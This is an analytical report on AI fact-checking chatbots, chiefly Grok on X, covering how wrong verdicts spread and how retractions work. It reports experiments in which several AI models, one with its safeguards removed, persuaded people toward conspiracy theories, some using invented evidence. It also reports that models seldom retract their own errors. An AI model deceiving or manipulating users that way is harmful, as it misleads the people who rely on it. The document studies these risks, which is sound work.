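On October 18, 2025, MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a huge crowd on Boston Common at a "No Kings" protest against Donald Trump. An AI program that drafts Community Notes then proposed a note dating the footage to 2017. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, reporting for BBC Verify, found that the note linked to three pages about 2017 protests in Boston, none of which supported the date. Raters never approved the note, but Grok seems to have found it and repeatedly told people that the footage was old.

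Pro-Trump influencers and others shared screenshots of the draft note and Grok's answer as proof that the protesters were exaggerating their numbers. Senator Ted Cruz reshared a post with the footage and accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". PolitiFact (2025) rated the claim false, and the post later disappeared from Cruz's account. Grok eventually corrected itself, citing BBC Verify. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the program that drafted the note also posted a correction.

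The wrong date had passed from one AI to another, then to the people who asked Grok, anyone reading those threads, and a US senator's followers. Nobody appears to have counted how many people it reached at each step, but other studies give some idea of how far a typical verdict spreads.

### The person who asked

People who ask Grok about a post usually get its verdict hours before they could see any other. Wack and Warren started with 47,899 requests and excluded those about replies and deleted posts, which left 29,294 posts. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. X displayed a Community Note on only 968 of the posts, or 3.3%, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Only 55 posts, about one in 530, already had a note when someone first asked Grok about them.

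Even these figures slightly understate how slow the notes were, because the researchers sampled a tenth of all requests, and the real first request about a post often came before the first one in their sample.

Most of the delay seems to come from rating the notes. When a post received a note, somebody typically wrote the first one within about half an hour of the first request, and 45.5% of the time that note came before the request.

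People who asked Grok could seldom check its answers, since only 30.4% of them named or linked a source. Many may also have used Grok too little to learn how often it is wrong. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users had prompted Grok only once, though this overstates the share of one-time users because a random sample will often include just one of a regular user's prompts.

### One model and many people asking

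Thousands of people can ask the same model the same question. If it makes a mistake, they may all get the same wrong answer, whereas separate human checkers would tend to make mistakes on different claims.

Suppose 100 people ask about each of 100 true claims, and every checker wrongly answers "false" 10% of the time. The table compares checkers that make mistakes independently with a single model that always gives the same answer to the same question. The last row uses the 12.75-point fall in belief that DeVerna and colleagues measured after a wrong "false" verdict.

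| | Independent checkers | One model that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 10,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Claims on which most people get a wrong answer | Almost certainly none | About 10 |
| Chance that a second answer repeats a given mistake | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that at least two of three answers are wrong | 2.8% | 10% |
| Average fall in belief | About 1.3 points on every claim | 12.75 points on about 10 claims, none on the rest |

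An audit would find the same error rate for both services. But the independent checkers give most people the right answer on any given claim, while the model gives everyone who asks the wrong answer on ten of the claims. Asking again reveals most of the independent checkers' mistakes but none of the model's.

Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes, because their answers vary. Let *q* be the chance of a wrong answer on a particular claim. The chance that two people who ask about the same claim both get a wrong answer is then

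*m*² + *v*,

where *m* is the average of *q* across claims and *v* is its variance. For the independent checkers, *q* is always 10%, so *v* is zero and the result is 1%. For the model that repeats itself, *q* is 100% on a tenth of claims and zero on the others. That makes *v* 0.09 and the result 10%. An operator can estimate *v* by putting each audit question to its model several times.

About 34% of Grok's early answers about the wrecked-airport video wrongly confirmed the damage, so a person who got one of those and asked again had roughly a two-in-three chance of getting an answer that did not. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) describes a similar case, in which Grok told some users that a new police video of a London crowd dated from 2020 but gave many others the right date.

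Asking a different model is probably a better check than asking the same one twice. Grok and Perplexity sometimes flatly contradicted each other in *@Grok Is This True?*, so they don't always make the same errors. They could still make the same mistake if both relied on the same bad source, such as the draft note about Boston.

Human checkers are not fully independent either. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the top 1% of note authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024. AI programs now write many notes too. The online publication Indicator found that eight of them produced 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. A flaw in one of these programs could affect a large share of all notes, though human raters still have a chance to stop each note.

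### Onlookers in the thread

Most of Grok's public replies reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of 169,137 exchanges, the median reply received 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. An impression means only that the reply appeared on someone's screen, and some of the 44 probably came from the person who asked.

Small audiences add up, however. If half of all replies get at least 44 impressions each, 1,000 replies get at least 22,000 in total. If a tenth of those replies are wrong and are seen as often as the rest, the wrong ones get at least 2,200. The real total is probably much higher, because some replies appear under posts that millions see, such as the airport video.

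The posts that attract the most questions seem more likely to be false. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a plain verdict, it called 51.4% of posts true, but counting each request separately lowered that share to 46.9%. A wrong verdict in a busy thread is therefore slightly more likely to be one that calls a false post true.

In most experiments on AI verdicts, participants are more like onlookers than people who asked for a fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues' 12.75-point estimate, for instance, comes from participants who had not asked for ChatGPT's answers. It may therefore apply better to people who come across a Grok reply than to those who request one. However, participants paid to read headlines probably read a verdict more carefully than someone scrolling past.

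### Why notes cannot confirm a true post

A Community Note appears under the post itself, where far more people see it than see a reply from Grok. In principle, a note can outweigh a wrong "true" verdict by telling readers that the post is misleading. X has no equivalent for a wrong "false" verdict, because it never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, although contributors can write them.

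Wack and Warren traced this to the public code that scores the notes. Both rules that can promote a note to display skip any note that calls a post "not misleading", however well raters scored it. The rules that reject notes apply to these notes too. X stopped giving them statuses in March 2022, after finding that raters often considered them unnecessary. It later resumed giving them statuses other than "helpful", and its documentation mentions plans to allow "helpful" as well.

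Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on 1,557 of the posts that people had asked Grok about, or 27.3% of all notes on the sampled posts. Raters marked these notes "helpful" more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% versus 50.0%). Across Community Notes since 2023, confirming notes have scored a few points lower than the others on average, so raters may value them most on posts that people already doubt.

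In the Boston case, a note under Cruz's post could have said that the footage was not from 2017, but the original footage could not have carried a note confirming that it was genuine. People who saw the footage and then read Grok's wrong answer would have had to find the correction somewhere else.

Notes rarely contradict wrong "true" verdicts either. X displayed a note on 1.6% of the posts that Grok had called true, and 37.4% of those notes addressed the post's framing, context or details rather than its central claim. So about 1% of Grok's "true" verdicts had a note disputing the central claim. If 5% of Grok's "true" verdicts were wrong, at least four in five of those errors had no such note.

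### The decline in Community Notes

If Grok has drawn people away from Community Notes, even fewer of Grok's errors will be corrected. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok joined X on March 7, 2025, to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after Grok joined, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly.

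The decline continued in the first ten months of 2025, when Indicator (2025) counted 26% fewer notes than in the same months of 2024 and 8.4% fewer active authors per month. These figures imply that the average active author wrote about 19% fewer notes.

It is harder to say how much of this Grok caused. A projection from three months of data is unreliable, and it would include the effects of anything else that changed that spring. Submissions had already started to fall in February, the month before Grok arrived, when Musk alleged without evidence that foreign governments were gaming the system. The comparison year, 2024, was full of elections, which give people more to write notes about. Japan did better than the rest of the world, which a general switch to Grok would not explain by itself.

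Renault, Mosleh and Rand also saw the number of proposed notes fall substantially. They suspect that chatbots are partly replacing notes, but Indicator quotes them as saying that the paper "does not provide evidence of a causal effect".

After they accounted for features such as likes and replies, Bobek and colleagues found that the number of Grok prompts on a post did not reliably predict whether anyone requested a note or whether the post got a helpful one. This suggests that contributors do not react to what happens in Grok's threads. But it doesn't rule out that Grok caused a general decline in notes, because a contributor who gives up on notes stops writing them on every post, including those with few prompts. The researchers say their data cannot show whether Grok influences notes.

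X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers at times of high demand, which may make it possible to test whether people use Grok and notes as substitutes. If requests for notes rise as soon as a limit begins and drop when it ends, they probably do. The test would have to account for the news events that cause the high demand, since those could also increase requests for notes.

Fewer notes could also make Grok less accurate. It began citing the note on the airport video a minute after the note became visible, so approved notes are one source it uses to correct its errors.

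### Posts that carry no label

A "false" label can also change what people believe about unlabeled posts. If some false posts carry a warning, readers may assume somebody has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. In the second, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the label was a red "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines.

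| Headline | Rated accurate, no labels shown | Rated accurate, some labels shown | Would share, no labels shown | Would share, some labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | 22.0% | 18.7% | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, without a warning | 22.0% | 22.9% | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a warning | 53.0% | 54.2% | 40.9% | 44.5% |

In the first experiment, belief in false headlines without a warning rose by only 0.9 points. Average belief in all 12 false headlines still fell by 1.2 points and belief in the true ones rose by 1.2, so the warnings improved discernment by 2.4 points. Willingness to share false headlines without a warning rose more than belief in them did, by 6.4 points.

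The overall result depends on how many false posts get a label. If a share *w* of them do, and the effects stay the same size, average belief in false headlines changes by

−3.3*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

points. This is a reduction only when *w* is above about 21%. The same calculation for sharing gives about 32%. X displayed notes on just 7.0% of the posts that Grok called false, which is far below both thresholds.

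That comparison probably exaggerates the problem on X. Readers who rarely see a note have little reason to think anyone has checked the rest of their feed, whereas participants in the second experiment had read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. The effect is more worrying for an AI service that labels much of a feed and so gives the impression that it has checked everything.

Adding labels to true headlines solved the problem. When three-quarters of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, people were slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than they had been without any labels. Community Notes cannot use this remedy while X refuses to display notes confirming that a post is accurate.

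All the warnings in these experiments were correct. Nobody seems to have tested whether a wrong "false" label also makes unlabelled posts more believable, but it probably does, because readers seldom know that the label is wrong. If so, one wrong label would lower belief in a true claim and somewhat raise belief in unlabelled false ones.

### Screenshots

The median of zero reposts for Grok's verdicts in Bobek and colleagues' data counts only reposts of the reply itself. It misses screenshots shared in new posts, which is how the verdict spread in the Boston case, because X records no link between a screenshot and the reply it shows. No study appears to have measured how often people share AI verdicts this way, or whether they share wrong ones more than right ones.

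A screenshot also leaves out context that would help a reader doubt the verdict. The draft note about Boston was visible only to certain users, and raters had not yet judged it. Once a screenshot of it circulated, anyone could see it and many could mistake it for an approved note. NewsGuard's Sofia Rubinson told CJR that this was the first time she could remember a false claim spreading from a note that raters had not finished judging. A screenshot also stays the same if Grok later corrects itself in the thread.

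People who share screenshots also choose which answers to share. Grok's answers vary, which helps someone who asks twice to check an answer, but also helps someone who wants a particular one. If 34% of the answers about a video are wrong and each is independent, a person who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to post. They could also search for a wrong answer Grok had given somebody else.

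If partisans mainly share the verdicts that embarrass their opponents, most of the verdicts in the most widely seen posts could be wrong, even with a tool that is right nine times in ten. An audit based on users' questions would miss this selective sharing.

### Other models that read the verdict

Chatbots search the web and X before they answer, so one model can repeat another's mistake. In Boston, the error went from an AI-written note to Grok. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes errors going from Grok to notes written by people. After a viral post claimed that a batch of about 24,000 votes included none for the candidate Spencer Pratt, some of the incorrect notes that people proposed in response cited Grok as evidence.

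X's own AI note-drafting tool made a different mistake on the same post, which had 2.9 million views. It confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown, though the numbers resulted only from a delay in the Associated Press's count. The tool later updated its draft, and none of the incorrect notes received enough agreement to appear.

These two cases could form a loop in which Grok makes a mistake, a contributor cites it in a proposed note, and Grok then finds the note and treats it as independent confirmation. Neither case shows the whole loop. An operator could make such a loop less likely by keeping unapproved notes and the model's own earlier verdicts out of the material the model searches.

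Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated a slower version of this process, in which AI-written articles become sources for later ones. The simulation covered 12 facts, each with a true account and a false one that changed an essential detail, such as a date or place. Four language models wrote short articles over five rounds, using sources in which false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one. From the third round on, one set of writers received the previous round's articles among their sources, and a comparison set received outside material of the same length instead.

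In the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when writers reused earlier ones and in 85 of 96 when they did not. But fewer articles explicitly endorsed the claim with reuse (14) than without it (22). With reuse, the models more often reported the claim as something others were saying. For example, one false account wrongly placed a NASA briefing in Houston, and an article repeated this as "Most community posts place the event in Houston".

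The increase in false claims is weak evidence of a general tendency. It comes from seven articles, and one model, Kimi K2.6, wrote six of them. Some of the articles stated the false claim in order to reject it. Without those, the increase is only from 70 articles to 74. Endorsement fell in three of the four models, and a second AI annotator found an even larger fall, from 19 articles to 9.

Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles before the models read them. Over two runs, this made almost no difference. The next articles stated the claim without rejecting it 35 and 36 times out of 48 with the detail left in, and 36 times in both runs with it removed. The other sources still contained the claim, so the models picked it up again. Correcting one page may likewise do little to stop a chatbot from repeating a wrong verdict if its search also returns several uncorrected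 copies.

Nobody has run the same test on fact-checks, but a wrong verdict could spread in a similar way. A journalist might report that Grok had dated the Boston footage to 2017 without saying whether Grok was right, and the article would still contain the wrong date when the next model processed it.

The simulation involved no human readers, so it cannot show whether people would believe a false claim less when an article attributes it to others. DeVerna and colleagues' results for unsure verdicts suggest that cautious wording does not always protect readers.

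## Estimating what a retraction undoes in those who see it

Suppose an operator finds that its chatbot wrongly dated genuine protest footage to 2017, and that everyone who saw the wrong answer also sees a retraction. Psychologists have studied similar situations since 1988, mostly with invented news reports. They usually find that a retraction reduces the original claim's influence but does not eliminate it. They call the remaining influence the continued influence effect.

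### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiment on this effect, which Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, used a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (2023), Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek repeated it in French with 44 people, who read the story as 15 short messages. For one group, the sixth message mentioned reports of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet before the fire. In the thirteenth, a police investigator said the closet had been empty. The control group read in the sixth message that the closet was empty, and never read about paint or gas.

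Everyone then answered six questions about what had probably happened, such as where the explosions took place. For each question, they divided ten points among four answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas. People who had read the claim and its retraction gave the paint-and-gas answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 in the control group. An even split would give those answers 15 points, so the control group hardly favoured them. The two groups remembered the story about equally well.

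The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. With only 44 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29. The experiment also had no group that read the claim without the retraction, so it shows that some influence remained but not how much the retraction removed.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) did include such a group. People who read the retraction mentioned the paint and gas less often than people who read only the claim. But in two further experiments, which Laurent and colleagues describe, people who read the claim and its retraction mentioned them no more often than people who read only the retraction. The retraction may have worked completely, or people may have got the idea from the retraction itself, which described "a closet reportedly containing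 cans of oil paint and gas cylinders". If the second explanation is right, an operator that shows a retraction to people who never saw the wrong verdict may give some of them the wrong idea.

The type of question also matters. Ecker (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, notes that people who remember the retraction may still argue that the volatile materials made the fire intense, or that the insurer could refuse to pay because of negligence. Similarly, someone who saw Grok's wrong date for the Boston footage might later accept the correct date but still think that the organisers exaggerate their crowds. An operator that asks readers only about the date would miss this.

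### How much remains on average

Researchers measure a retraction's success in two ways. The correction effect compares people who saw the claim and the retraction with people who saw only the claim. The persistence effect compares people who saw both with people who never saw the claim. Both effects are usually reported as *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

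*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, combined results from 6,878 people. Its estimates of *d* were 2.41–3.08 for the effect of the misinformation, 1.14–1.33 for the effect of correction and 0.75–1.06 for the misinformation's persistence after correction. Using the middle of each range, the correction effect is 45% of the misinformation effect, which suggests that corrections undid a little less than half of it. But the persistence effect is 33% of the misinformation effect, which would mean corrections undid about two-thirds. The two answers probably differ because they do not come from exactly the same experiments.

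*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found that much less of the misinformation's influence remained after correction. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, the remaining influence was a correlation of 0.05 (a *d* of about 0.1), which was barely statistically significant. The meta-analyses agree that corrections work, but disagree about whether a large part of the influence remains or very little.

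A later dispute shows how such averages can mislead. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of misinformation about science which concluded that attempts to debunk it were, on average, "not successful". They had averaged correction effects with persistence effects, counting persistence as negative. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 30 to 70, and a retraction lowers it to 50. The retraction has removed 20 points and left 20, so this method gives an average of zero even though the retraction undid half of the claim's effect.

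Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*) and Simmons (2025, *Meaningless Means #4*) criticised this method. Simmons analysed the two effects separately and found a *d* of 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. Chan and Albarracin (2025, *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*) defended the combined measure, partly because most experiments report only one of the two effects. But they agreed that corrections have an effect, which they estimated at 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50).

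Their data also suggest that researchers have left unpublished some experiments in which corrections failed and some in which little misinformation persisted. Both averages may therefore be too high. Simmons warns against quoting even the separate averages, because the experiments behind them are so different.

Corrections also work better on misinformation made up for a study than on real-world misinformation. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a correlation of 0.48 between corrections and reduced belief when researchers had made up the misinformation, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. A wrong AI verdict resembles made-up misinformation in that readers have often only just heard it, but like real-world misinformation, it may concern a politician they have disliked for years.

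### Why the influence continues

Psychologists have two main explanations, which could both be partly right. According to the retrieval-failure account, people remember both the claim and the retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the retraction takes effort. According to the model-updating account, the problem begins when people read the retraction. They have already built a mental model of the event in which paint and gas caused the explosions. The retraction removes that cause without supplying another, and people often keep the old model rather than accept one with a gap.

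Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested these explanations with 435 people in the UK. Participants read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each reporter was either a credible journalist or a blogger with a record of misleading claims. Some participants learned about each reporter before reading that reporter's statement. The rest learned this only after reading the statement and answering questions about what they thought had happened.

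After a 45-minute delay, everyone rated statements, such as one about whether the company should take responsibility. By then, all of them had been told how credible both reporters were, some before reading and others after. The reporters' credibility affected only the people who had learned about it before reading. For them, a credible retraction weakened the claim's influence about as much as a credible original source strengthened it. If continued influence came only from what people retrieved during the final test, credibility should have affected both groups.

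This is good evidence against an explanation based only on retrieval. People's accounts of the event immediately after the retraction also correlated with their final answers at 0.57. Some of this correlation would exist anyway, because both sets of questions covered similar matters. Participants who learned about the reporters late may also have forgotten what they learned. The experiment used only one story, with participants aged 18 to 32.

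The result still suggests that an operator can't undo a wrong verdict just by announcing later that its model was unreliable. When people did not yet know the original reporter's reputation, they accepted the claim roughly as readily as if it had come from the credible journalist. The result also suggests that operators should begin a retraction by identifying who checked the claim, since readers may not take that into account if they see it afterward.

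### What makes a retraction stronger

If people keep a false claim because it fills a gap, a retraction should work better when it offers a replacement. Hey and colleagues cite several experiments in which an alternative explanation reduced the false claim's continued influence but often didn't eliminate it. Connor Desai and Reimers told some participants that the warehouse fire was arson. This reduced references to paint and gas, but not clearly more than the plain retraction did. The two groups had only 21 and 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

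Explaining how the mistake happened seems to help less. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse story to 365 people as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, while others also read that the false report had been an honest error or a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced references to the misinformation, with no detectable difference between them. A second experiment also found no benefit from explaining the mistake. For the Boston footage, "this shows the October 18 protest" is probably more useful to readers than "our chatbot relied on an unapproved note", although an operator may have other good reasons to publish both.

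A warning can help if people see it before the misinformation. *Explicit warnings* found that telling people in detail about the continued influence effect before they read a story reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that news organisations do not always check their facts helped less. The notice that "AI can make mistakes" is closer to the general reminder. A more specific notice might work better, but the operator would have to show it with every verdict, because it does not know in advance which ones are wrong. The notice might also make people discard accurate verdicts.

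Warnings given after the misinformation are less certain to work. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reported no known tests of them in experiments on continued influence. The result for late information about sources suggests they would have little effect.

The same paper concludes that corrections with an explanation work better than simple retractions. *Debunking* found that experiments with detailed corrections had larger correction effects, but also larger persistence effects. This was a correlation across experiments, so researchers may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge. The format of a correction appears to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared several formats in four experiments and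 found little difference.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. An operator's retraction of its chatbot's verdict could therefore be more effective than a newspaper's report that the verdict was wrong. But corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the misinformation several times, or when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions may apply to a popular chatbot that has given the same wrong answer for two days.

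Admitting a mistake could also change how people see the operator. According to *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. A retraction might make the operator look more honest but less expert, and the paper's experiments do not show which effect would matter more.

### Fading and backfire

A retraction's effect can also fade. *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes an experiment in which 100 students rated their belief in 20 myths and 20 facts, then learned which were true. They rated their belief again immediately, half an hour later or a week later. Belief in the myths fell after the correction, then partly recovered over the week.

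One likely reason is that people forget the details of a correction while the myth still feels familiar. An operator that surveys readers minutes after a retraction will therefore probably overestimate its lasting effect. It should survey some of them a week later.

More alarmingly, a correction might make people believe the false claim more than they did before. Several attempts to replicate this backfire effect have failed (Swire-Thompson, 2022). One explanation for the apparent effect is unreliable measurement. People's ratings of the same claim vary from day to day, so some will rise after a correction even if the correction did nothing. Without a control group that rates the claims twice and sees no correction, researchers can mistake this rise for backfire.

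Swire-Thompson and colleagues did include such a group in two experiments, and no claim backfired more with a correction than without one. The claims that seemed most likely to backfire tended to have the least reliable ratings.

Backfire may still happen in unusual conditions, though van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describe it as fairly rare. In *When scientific sources fail to convince*, Lande-Brenner, Ecker and Mayo (2026) tested corrections that cited scientific sources in a simulated WhatsApp conversation about Covid-19 vaccines. A correction backfired in the uncertain conditions of early 2021, and one shown to vaccine sceptics in 2024 had no benefit. Operators should test retractions on topics like this, but the evidence gives them little reason to withhold retractions in general.

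### When a second AI corrects the first

The most encouraging results come from conversations in which one AI corrected another. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 took part. They then discussed the theory with an AI instructed to argue for or against it.

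The first study used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. The conversations typically lasted about five minutes. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, while arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1.

The people whose belief the AI had strengthened then read that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to persuade them, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak, ending 5.8 points below where it had started.

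The second study used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The pattern was the same, and belief fell by 15.4 points after the correction. The table shows the change from people's starting belief at each stage. Some figures are adjusted for starting belief, so they do not add up exactly.

| Change from starting belief (points) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
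| After an AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After a second AI then corrected the first | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After an AI argued against the theory, with no earlier persuasion | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The fourth study used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. The older GPT-4o wrote all the corrections, yet they again reversed the increases. An operator may therefore be able to correct a model's wrong answer without using a more persuasive model.

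In the same study, people whom an AI had argued out of a theory still believed it less after receiving a correction of any false claims the AI had made. This suggests that an operator can correct a wrong detail in the explanation of a right verdict without losing the verdict's benefit.

### Why this correction did so well

The correction had several advantages over the retraction in the warehouse story. It came within minutes, and it answered each false claim in the conversation instead of adding one sentence to a news report. Everyone had to complete it, after first reading that the AI had probably misled them. The researchers measured belief right afterward, before the correction's effect had time to fade, and did not measure it again later.

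Lasting effects are possible. In an earlier experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories reduced belief in them for at least two months, but the participants had not just heard another AI argue for those theories.

It is also hard to tell how much of the fall in belief came from the written notice and how much from the second conversation, because people read the notice first and the researchers did not measure belief between the two. Some of the fall could have come just from learning that the first AI had been told to persuade them. When a chatbot makes an unintended mistake, readers don't have that reason to discount its answer.

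Comparing people's final belief with their starting belief also makes the correction look more complete than it may have been. Experiments on continued influence normally compare people who saw misinformation and a correction with people who never saw the misinformation. The last row of the table is the closest to that comparison. In the first study, people who heard only arguments against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, while people who had first heard arguments for it ended only 5.8 points below. The gap is about 6 points in that study and about 10 in the second.

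These gaps could be a continued influence effect, but the comparison is imperfect. The AI that argued against the theory tried to refute it as persuasively as possible, whereas the AI that made the correction only had to rebut false claims. In a better test, some people who had never heard the arguments for the theory would have the same correcting conversation, changed only where it refers to the earlier one.

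In the third study, GPT-4o's case for the theory still raised belief by 4.6 points when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. If a chatbot reaches a wrong verdict this way, there may be few false statements for a retraction to list. The operator would need to state plainly that the verdict was wrong and supply the missing context.

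People's trust in AI rose slightly more after an AI had argued for a theory than after it had argued against one. But the experiments measured trust before the correction, so they do not show whether learning about the deception lowered it again. That question matters to an operator worried that retractions will drive its users away.

### Restoring belief in something true

Nearly all of this evidence is about persuading people to stop believing something false, which an operator has to do after a wrong "true" verdict. After a wrong "false" verdict, the operator has to persuade people to believe something true that it told them to reject.

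The experiments by Costello and colleagues can't show whether this works equally well. In the first three studies, only people who had heard arguments for a theory received a correction. In the fourth, about half of the 1,272 participants heard arguments against their theory. The fact-checks rated only 2% of the conspiracy theories as true. If that rate held in this group, only about a dozen people had a true belief to recover, far too few to draw a conclusion.

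Restoring belief in a true claim may be easier than undoing belief in a false one. Retracting the cause of the warehouse fire leaves the fire unexplained, but when a wrong "false" verdict is retracted, the original claim supplies the explanation. If the Boston footage is genuine, it shows a large crowd because a large crowd was there. In the experiment with myths and facts, confirming a fact changed belief more durably over a week than retracting a myth did. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a correct "true" verdict raised trust in a true headline about as much as a wrong "false" verdict lowered it.

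However, the people in those experiments had not first heard the same source call the claim false. When a checker calls a claim false and then true, people may decide that the checker is unreliable or that the matter is disputed. The first verdict may also have led them to distrust the newspaper that reported the claim, and a retraction that deals only with the claim may not restore that trust. Raising confidence may be harder than lowering it, as He and colleagues' results for false headlines suggested.

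The wording of a retraction could also affect how well it works. "We were wrong to say that this photograph is fake" repeats the wrong verdict and leaves readers to work out that the photograph is genuine. An operator could first state "This photograph is genuine," then admit the error, and test whether this works better than the admission alone.

An economics experiment gives a hint of how much of a wrong verdict's effect might remain after a retraction. In *Learning versus Unlearning*, people changed their beliefs about one-third less when researchers withdrew earlier information than when they provided new information that should have had the same effect. In the published version, Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) report that their results held across different groups of participants and variations in the design. The shortfall did not depend on people being attached to a false story,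 so it may also apply to a withdrawn "false" verdict. The result also suggests that an operator should provide new evidence for the true claim when it withdraws its verdict.

If a retraction undid roughly 45% to 67% of the 12.75-point fall that DeVerna and colleagues found, as the midpoints from *Debunking* suggest, belief would still be about 4 to 7 points too low, and between one reader in 24 and one in 14 would still reject a true headline after seeing the retraction. If the retraction fell one-third short, as in the economics experiment, about 4 points of the fall would also remain. The remaining loss would be much smaller if Walter and Tukachinsky's smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

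All of these figures come from experiments on other kinds of information. None of the experiments described here showed people an AI's wrong "false" verdict on a true claim and then withdrew it. They also didn't withdraw an unjustified warning to see whether belief in accurate information recovered. The 2017 experiment with the C-SPAN recording, for example, measured the damage from an unjustified warning but not the effect of retracting it.

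A direct test would show people true headlines and randomly assign them to see no verdict, a wrong "false" verdict, a wrong "false" verdict followed by a retraction, or only a correct "true" verdict. The last group is needed because the retraction also tells people that the headline is true. Without it, a retraction that brought belief back to the level of the no-verdict group could seem to have undone all the damage, even if people still believed the headline less than they would have after a correct verdict.

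If each person judged one headline and answered only yes or no, the study would need about 2,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining loss of 4.2 points. It would need fewer if people rated their belief on a scale before and after. The researchers should also ask what people infer from the headline and whether they trust its publisher, then repeat the questions a week later.

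## Issuing a retraction that reaches the people misled

A retraction helps only the people who see it, and many people who read a wrong verdict never will. In 2024, Grok gave users false information about ballot deadlines in the US presidential election. It repeated the mistake for ten days, according to five secretaries of state quoted in Fortune (2024), and people shared the false information on several platforms, where it reached millions. X then changed Grok to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov. The change helped anyone who asked afterwards, but on its own it did nothing for those who had already read the false answer.

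An operator that wants to undo a wrong verdict has five things to do:

1. Detect the error and find every answer that contains it.
2. Change the model's future answers.
3. Amend or mark the old answers.
4. Notify the people who saw them.
5. Check that people who copied the verdict have corrected their copies.

Updating the model completes only the second step. It can help earlier readers only if they ask again, and about three-quarters of the users in Bobek and colleagues' sample of Grok exchanges appeared just once.

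### Detecting the error

Models rarely take back a wrong answer unprompted, so letting a model report its own errors would be the easiest way to detect them but would miss most. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested three small models: Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. In one example, a model is asked to name a politician born in New York City and answers Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession. They then had the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would retract it.

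Llama retracted 26% of these answers, Olmo 13% and Qwen 11%. On a second set of questions, which named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%.

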